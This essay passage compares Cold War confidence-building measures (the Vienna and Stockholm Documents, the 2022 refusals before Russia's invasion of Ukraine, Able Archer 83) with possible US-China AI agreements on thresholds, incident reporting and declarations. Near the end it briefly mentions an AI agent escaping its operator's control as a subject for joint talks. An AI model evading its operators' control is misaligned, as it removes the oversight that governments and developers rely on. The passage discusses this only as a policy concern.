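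Belarus responded more skilfully when Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked it about Union Resolve-2022, a joint exercise with Russian troops on its territory. It attended the meeting on 14 February but denied that the procedure applied, saying the exercise was below the thresholds. It also listed the briefings it had given, its invitations to military attachés and the more than 150 accredited journalists from 17 countries. The EU welcomed the dialogue but regretted that Belarus had not been open enough about the numbers, size and scope of the activities. Ten days after the meeting, Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarusian territory.

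### What a refusal is worth as evidence

The rules failed to prevent the attack. Nobody could compel Russia to answer or admit visitors, and it was willing to accept any embarrassment its silence caused. Darilek's double bind, in which an attacker must either expose its plan or give a warning by breaking the rules, deters only a government that needs surprise. Russia assembled its army in view of commercial satellites before it attacked.

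The request was of some use for a separate function, giving warning. Satellites had already shown where the Russian army was but not why it was there, and the request tested Russia's explanation. A government whose troops are training can easily name the exercise and give the date they will leave. Russia announced that some units were returning to base but would not say which ones or when. Canada's delegation asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true. The refusal reinforced the United States' concern that Russia could invade at any moment.

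Others drew weaker conclusions from the same silence. Germany and France called it disappointing and disrespectful, noted the announced withdrawals and said they would hold Russia to its word. Six days before the invasion, Ukraine's own delegation, which had described the build-up in detail and warned that military action was still possible, said it remained convinced that diplomacy would prevail.

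They had some reason for caution, because Moscow had refused to explain itself before without attacking straight away. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often governments with peaceful intentions also refuse. Suppose a neighbour puts the chance of an attack at 20%, and a government planning one would refuse to explain itself nine times in ten. If a government with no such plan would refuse only one time in ten, a refusal raises the chance of an attack to

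(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

If a harmless government would refuse three times in ten, perhaps from secrecy or annoyance, the same calculation gives 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an always secretive state gives less warning when it does have something to hide. They also suggest that an attacker would do better to copy Belarus than Russia, because an incomplete answer from a delegation that attends and lists its press tours is harder to interpret than a failure to attend.

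One advantage of refusal as evidence is that everyone can see it. A government without satellites had to rely on American or Ukrainian figures for the size of the Russian force, but its own diplomats could confirm that Russia had not come to the meeting.

### The Vienna Document since 2022

Verification had problems before the invasion. At the February meeting, Romania called on Russia to reopen its territory to inspections. Canada complained that Russia routinely used its right to inspect other states while doing as little as possible in return.

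In 2023 Russia also refused to take part in the annual exchange of military information. The news site Mamul.am, citing the Arms Control Association, reports that 50 countries had supplied their data by February of that year, four of them late. Ukraine, then at war, was one of the four. Moscow claimed that the Netherlands had stopped sending it Dutch data. If enough states respond to one another's omissions by withholding their own data, the exchange may continue only among countries that don't fear each other.

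Zapad-2025 showed that a state can follow the procedures when it wants to. In May 2025 Belarus announced that it would nearly halve the number of troops and move the exercise inland. BelTA's *Belarus’ Defense Ministry to invite foreign observers to Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that Belarus said this meant observers were no longer compulsory, but it would invite them anyway. A Belarusian defence official told TASS that the country had given 42 days' notice, listing about 6,850 participants, and had invited all 56 other states.

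*Observers from three NATO countries visit Zapad 2025 exercise in Belarus* (TASS, 2025) reports that 23 countries sent observers and names the United States, Turkey and Germany as the NATO members among them. A Russian statement circulated by the OSCE (2025) also gives the figure of 23 but includes Hungary. The OSCE's secretariat sent an observer too. Belarusian diplomats complained that NATO and EU states had ignored their invitation, and that some NATO members' attachés had withdrawn at the last moment on instructions (TASS). They added that other states had been entitled to carry out inspections during the exercise.

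Western governments could reasonably suspect that the invitation was for show. NATO had warned in 2017 against accepting "improvised and selective" transparency in place of the agreed rules, and the voluntary invitation let Belarus decide how much to reveal. But governments that stay away lose the chance to check whether the exercise matches its advance notice, which weakens their case if they accuse the host of secrecy.

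There is little prospect of improving the Vienna Document. In early December 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, the head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna talks, said discussions with the West on conventional arms could not work until they dealt with the root causes of the security crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)). Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reports her doubts about giving the OSCE any role in a future system. Russian experts at PIR Center had earlier listed what Moscow might want from a revised document, including data on rotating forces, rules for navies and inspections of American missile-defence bases in Europe. Washington had already rejected rules for navies at Stockholm.

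### The same gaps in an AI agreement

An AI agreement with a threshold would tempt developers to divide a large project into smaller ones. The European record suggests avoiding a phrase like "single activity" unless the text also defines it by purpose. For example, the agreement should count all the computation behind one model, even if the work is split among different names, sites or subsidiaries. Notices could also list related work below the threshold, which Stockholm did not require. Developers and their governments would argue over what counts as related, but they would at least have to defend dividing the project.

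Reports on the total computing power of large data centres would make it easier to notice a project that had been secretly split to stay below the threshold. If both sides also regularly gave notice of some projects below the threshold, a series of projects just under it would stand out, as the declared figures for Zapad did. The United States told the OSCE that NATO members already give such notice of their exercises.

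For systems that a company or ministry uses internally and never releases, the duty to declare must begin with first use, which outsiders can hardly observe. Each government could therefore declare every year all systems in use above the agreed level, or sign a statement of "none" if it has nothing to declare. Without this requirement, a government that declares nothing may have no such systems or may be hiding them. A leak or a later product may show that a signed "none" was false. The requirement would not expose a well-kept secret, but it would make officials ask their companies difficult questions before signing.

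The list of covered systems can create a similar gap. Miotto limits his study to AI in the kinds of weapons that the Vienna Document covers, so it excludes warships and nuclear command and control. An agreement based on his list would be easier to negotiate, but both sides should record what they have left out so that nobody is reassured by hearing nothing about a warship.

The weak point in incident reporting is that a government can decide an event was too minor to report, or keep investigating until a report no longer matters. An agreement can start the deadline when the operator first detects a problem, and allow corrections without treating them as admissions of bad faith. It should also give the other side a right to ask questions and, following Sweden's argument in 2022, require the government to answer by the deadline even if it thinks the incident falls below the reporting threshold.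 The government could still give a useless answer, but it could no longer claim that the other side had no right to ask.

Negotiators will probably want an exception for urgent work, such as repairing a dangerous flaw in a model already in use. They could limit how many times a year a state may use the exception, make it expire after a fixed number of days and require a full account afterwards. The alert exception in Europe had none of these limits.

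Finally, a refusal is informative only if governments normally answer. Russia called Ukraine's request a provocation, a claim that was easier to make because states had mostly used the procedure in crises. The United States and China could each agree to answer a few questions every year, even in quiet years, so that an unanswered question would be unusual. But with no third state as a witness, the state that refused could deny receiving the question or say it had already replied. An outside body that both sides accept could log the date of each question and reply without seeing their contents.

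## Judging whether the measures reduce danger

The absence of war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Europe after 1975 is not by itself evidence that the measures worked, because the alliances had not fought before 1975 either, when neither had to notify the other of its exercises. It is easier to check whether governments kept their promises, and after 1987 they mostly did. By December 1988, states had given notice of 86 activities, and only two notices were known to be late.

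Even that figure needs care, because a government can announce exercises for its own reasons. By early 1977 the Soviet Union had notified two under the Helsinki rules. According to a State Department paper from that year, reproduced by Unredacted (2014), both could have been well below the notification threshold of 25,000 troops. American officials suspected that Moscow wanted a bargaining chip for the coming review meeting in Belgrade. The paper also describes the Soviet army stalling for six months after Helsinki, until it reached a compromise with the foreign ministry.

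Better evidence would be a case in which a government was about to react to a rival's exercise, checked the notice and stood down. Governments rarely publish such decisions, so most of the available evidence is recollection. Lundin attended several of the large West German exercises that foreign officers could observe from 1987, and writes that some of the Soviet and East German visitors had never been to a Western country or met a Western soldier. An East German colonel asked a West German soldier on a Leopard II tank where he came from. The soldier answered "Drüben" ("over there"), meaning East Germany, and nobody spoke. Such meetings plausibly made each side's propaganda less convincing to the other's officers, but nobody measured the effect.

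### Stockholm or Gorbachev

Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, makes the favourable case. The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 with the American and Soviet foreign ministers present, although every other East-West arms negotiation had stopped by the end of 1983 because of NATO's new missiles in Europe. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, recalled that the ministers' meeting there brought some optimism into a gloomy picture. When Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in November 1985, Stockholm was the only arms negotiation in which their joint statement noted progress. Kosaka also argues that Moscow's acceptance of inspectors in 1986 opened the way to inspection in the INF Treaty, the treaties on strategic and conventional forces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

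The rival explanation is that Gorbachev's change of policy produced both the agreement and the calm that followed. A Soviet leader who wanted better relations would accept inspectors and also stop using exercises to frighten his neighbours, so inspections and calm would appear together even if inspections had no effect. Darilek, who on the whole admires the measures, finds no clear, direct connection between them and the 1990 treaty that cut conventional forces. He ties the cuts to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, with which Helsinki and Stockholm "had little to do". Lundin, who helped negotiate the measures, urges extreme caution about cause and effect. He points out that governments made many of the later cuts unilaterally, and that on-site inspection may have resulted from the thaw rather than helped bring it about.

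Comparing periods helps a little, because the rules and the political climate did not always change together.

| Period | Rules in force | East-West relations | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | Helsinki, voluntary | Détente, fading | Announced every manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops that NATO counted |
| 1980–84 | Helsinki, voluntary | Hostile | Went on giving notice, but Moscow withheld troop numbers for Zapad-81 and put pressure on Poland |
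| 1987–90 | Stockholm, binding, with inspection | Improving fast | Complied almost fully |
| 2014–22 | Vienna Document, stricter still | Hostile | Russia declared figures just below the thresholds and refused to explain its build-up before invading Ukraine |

Compliance followed the state of relations more closely than the strictness of the rules, which favours the Gorbachev explanation. The annual calendars also favour it, because the number of planned activities fell from 47 for 1987 to 31 for 1989 even though the Stockholm text did not require states to hold fewer exercises of ordinary size.

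But diplomats agreed the conference's mandate in September 1983, eighteen months before Gorbachev took power and only days after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. By Kosaka's account, the prospect of the conference had helped keep the Madrid meeting going after Poland imposed martial law. When Gorbachev wanted to show that Soviet policy had changed, a negotiation was already under way, with an agreed zone up to the Urals and a standing demand for verification. He could have shown it elsewhere, and soon did in the nuclear talks, though probably not as early. The measures deserve credit for giving him that earlier opportunity, a much smaller achievement than ending the Cold War.

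The sharpest criticism of confidence-building measures is that they work only where they are least needed. Friendly governments comply easily and have little to fear from each other, while a government that plans to attack will cheat or refuse. The last two rows of the table fit that description. Darilek answers that the measures have their best chance early in a rapprochement, when rivals still distrust each other but have some political will to reduce the danger, and that they matter less after a deeper reconciliation. He adds that the talks and the existing commitments survived Afghanistan, the missile dispute and the crackdown in Poland. Their survival kept diplomats in contact, but it did not stop the intimidation of Poland.

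### Able Archer 83

NATO's Able Archer exercise of 1983 is a more direct test of the theory, since it is the best-known case of an exercise that a rival may have mistaken for preparations to attack. Able Archer was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise decisions and messages with few or no troops in the field. NATO held it every year to rehearse the release of nuclear weapons. In 1983 it was the last part of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that included Reforger, for which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. In Able Archer's script, the Warsaw Pact had invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons. From 7 to 11 November, the staffs practised responding with nuclear strikes.

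Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later said that Moscow had feared a real first strike. Some Soviet forces certainly behaved unusually. A US government editorial note held by the National Security Archive quotes Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe. On 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to fly within 30 minutes. If the order applied throughout East Germany, it covered at least 108 aircraft. A later report described another Soviet air army making "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots advised against raising the American alert. He had not yet seen the second report, and wrote that he did not know what he would have advised if he had.

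In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles examined East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and found no sign that political leaders expected an attack. East German officers knew the exercise script beforehand and told their superiors that it did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. The Czechoslovak intelligence report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page. The Soviet Politburo's first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. RYaN, the KGB warning project that supposedly raised the alarm, was still at the research stage, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986.

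Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, puts more weight on the alert. She accepts that East German intelligence reported calmly, but argues that some Soviet commanders did wonder whether the exercise hid an attack. American analysts in 1984 drew the opposite conclusion from the same alert, reasoning that Moscow would have readied far more than selected air units if it had expected a nuclear attack. According to the US government's editorial note, the motive for the alert "remains unclear". Miles has the stronger evidence about the political leadership, but it does not settle what air commanders believed, and many Soviet military and KGB files are still closed.

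No confidence-building rule then in force covered Able Archer. The Helsinki threshold was 25,000 troops, and the OSCE notes that it counted only people, not weapons or equipment. A headquarters exercise rehearsing nuclear release could involve far fewer troops. The later Stockholm rules would not have covered Able Archer either, because they applied to divisions and brigades in the field. The 1971 nuclear agreement dealt with accidents and real missile launches, but NATO was only simulating launches.

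Reforger, by contrast, involved about 40,000 troops, by Unredacted's figure. In 1976 American officials had looked for a way to avoid announcing it by calling it a "movement" instead of a "manoeuvre", because the Final Act did not require governments to announce movements. Unredacted infers that Washington probably gave no notice in 1983. But a British minister told parliament in November 1984 that NATO members gave notice of all their manoeuvres in Europe above 25,000 troops and many smaller ones (Hansard (1984)). He did not name Reforger 83, so the question remains open, but the rest of NATO's record makes the inference doubtful.

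If Miles is right that Able Archer caused little alarm, announcing it would probably have made little difference. Warsaw Pact intelligence had watched the exercise for years and could recognise the 1983 version as one of a series. Holst hoped announcements would make exercises recognisable in this way, although here the information came from spies and intercepted signals. According to Heuser, Western governments seem to have left some known spies in place because they expected Moscow to trust stolen documents more than public statements. But she notes that nobody in the West controlled which pages reached Moscow or how an analyst there explained them.

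If some Soviet commanders were afraid, a notice could have told them the exercise's dates and purpose, but a commander who suspected a trick would have expected a reassuring notice anyway. Although no agreement required it, the White House did something more convincing by keeping Reagan and Vice President Bush out of the exercise so that Moscow would see it was only a rehearsal.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, is persuaded by Miles but doubts that Able Archer reveals much about how stable the superpower relationship was, because the Soviet side knew the exercise so well. An unfamiliar exercise might have gone differently. The case is uncomfortable for AI because the activity that caused the dispute was small, took place indoors and consisted largely of messages, while the rules of the time were based on troop numbers.

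The scare may also have affected policy whether or not it was real. Torigian cites Reagan's diaries as evidence that he sought a steadier relationship with the Soviets partly because he believed they were afraid. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, denied this in 1988, saying Reagan had always planned to build up strength first and negotiate in his second term.

### Six conditions, then and now

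Whatever credit the CSCE measures deserve, they operated in circumstances that the United States and China share only in part.

| Condition | Europe, 1986 | United States and China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared fear | Yes | Partly |
| Visible, countable objects | Yes, for land forces | Chips and buildings, but not models |
| Slow preparation | For armies, but not for missiles | For data centres, but not for software |
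| Rough parity | Yes, overall | Roughly, with China slightly behind |
| Rules that cost little military advantage | Yes, for the rules adopted | For an incident line, but not for access to models |
| Outside observation | Yes, with gaps | Of sites and released models |

In June 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov told a former American ambassador that war might come through miscalculation, and called this the two countries' "common foe". The CSCE states quarrelled bitterly over human rights but agreed that they wanted to avoid such a war. Washington and Beijing have a similar fear about the use of AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. Lonergan cites a 2021 position paper in which China warned of strategic miscalculation, but adds that Beijing also sees AI as a danger to the party's hold on power. Each government is also afraid of losing the AI race. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit,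 US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Better communication can reduce the fear of an accident, but it does much less to reduce the fear of losing the race.

Inspectors could count tanks, and they can count chips, but not models, which an owner can copy without building anything.

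It is easy to exaggerate how slow military preparations were in 1986. Moving divisions took weeks, so 42 days' notice was useful. But Gordievsky reported that the Soviets believed the United States could prepare a surprise nuclear attack in seven to ten days, and the CSCE rules did not address that. AI also involves both slow and fast steps. A large data centre takes many months to build, and neighbours can watch the construction, but once it is running, the owner can replace one model with another in minutes.

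The two alliances were never equal in every kind of force. The West worried about Soviet armour, while an American advisory board concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders had believed the overall balance was turning against them. This rough parity was workable because each side thought the other was ahead in something and so had a reason to want to observe its forces. In AI, Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind in the most advanced systems. A gap that small does not rule out a bargain, but the United States suspects that openness will help China copy its work, while China suspects that restraint is meant to keep it behind. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a rival's. Beijing called the charge groundless, and it objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up.

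The European rules asked little of states because negotiators dropped the more demanding ones. Lundin found it hard to imagine the states agreeing on anything that would severely limit offensive operations. In the later talks on conventional forces, NATO proposed locking tanks and guns in monitored storage and limiting how many could leave at once. The proposal failed, and Darilek observes that officials chose to cut their forces rather than accept limits on how they could use them. An AI incident line would also be a light burden, because it needs only a few officials and an occasional embarrassing message, whereas showing a rival how a model works could mean losing the lead over that rival.

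Even the Americans missed things when they watched Soviet forces from outside in the 1980s. During Able Archer, the Soviet air units facing central Germany stopped flying, and Perroots recalled that a week passed before anyone raised a warning. A weekend and a Soviet holiday had made the quiet look normal. Satellite images now show data centres but not what the chips compute. Today's observers do have one advantage over the NATO attachés of 1986, who could not test a Soviet division themselves. An American official can test a model that a Chinese company has released, and a Chinese official can often find a way to test an American one, though the models that matter most in a race may be unreleased.

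On this comparison, the analogy is strongest for warnings and routine contact and weakest for inspection, the part of the Stockholm Document that contemporaries admired most.

### The argument over the analogy

Supporters first argue that the measures would take little effort. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks an incident alert system is easily within reach for both countries. He also gives the doubters' reply, that it may go unused and that "little will change" in the competition between companies. Crisis communication failed in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that such risks are a reason to begin early, because the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis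 comes. Monthly talks between officials would not force a minister to answer, but the officials would know whom to call.

Experts also disagree about whether trust has to come first. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that an alert mechanism requires only that both sides recognise shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". The Stockholm conference partly supports both views. It opened in one of the most hostile winters of the Cold War, with very little trust on either side, but the inspections came only after a new Soviet leadership decided it wanted better relations.

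Supporters also hope that AI measures could move from voluntary to binding, as Europe's did. Darilek describes this as a building-block approach that starts with simple steps. Doubters can reply that Europe's progress was slow and needed Gorbachev, and that an AI agreement might be obsolete before its first review. Supporters can answer that the diplomats at Madrid did not know Gorbachev was coming either, and their work was ready when he came to power. Their answer on speed is weaker, because frequent reviews would help with outdated definitions, but governments would still have to agree on each change.

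Secrecy is a harder problem for supporters. A notice of a European exercise revealed little, whereas an AI developer's methods are valuable because rivals do not know them. Supporters can cite Darilek's observation that the act of exchanging information by agreement may build more confidence than the details do. On that view, the two governments could exchange contact points, emergency procedures and accounts of past accidents without disclosing methods, but vague information is also easy to falsify.

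Doubters also fear that a rival will use talks to collect intelligence or play for time. Both have Cold War precedents. After 1945 the four powers occupying Germany exchanged military liaison missions to improve relations, and all four soon used them to gather intelligence. At Stockholm, the head of the Soviet delegation initially had orders to muddle through and keep the conference going. Officials could use meetings about AI testing to learn which dangers the other side does not know how to test for. Supporters can accept this risk on subjects where each country would gain from the other's knowledge, such as how to stop an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control, and keep other subjects off the agenda.

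A rival gains less by stalling than it might seem, because these measures don't require the other side to wait. American and Chinese companies can both keep training models throughout a dialogue. Doubters who think the race itself is the main danger object to the measures for this reason.
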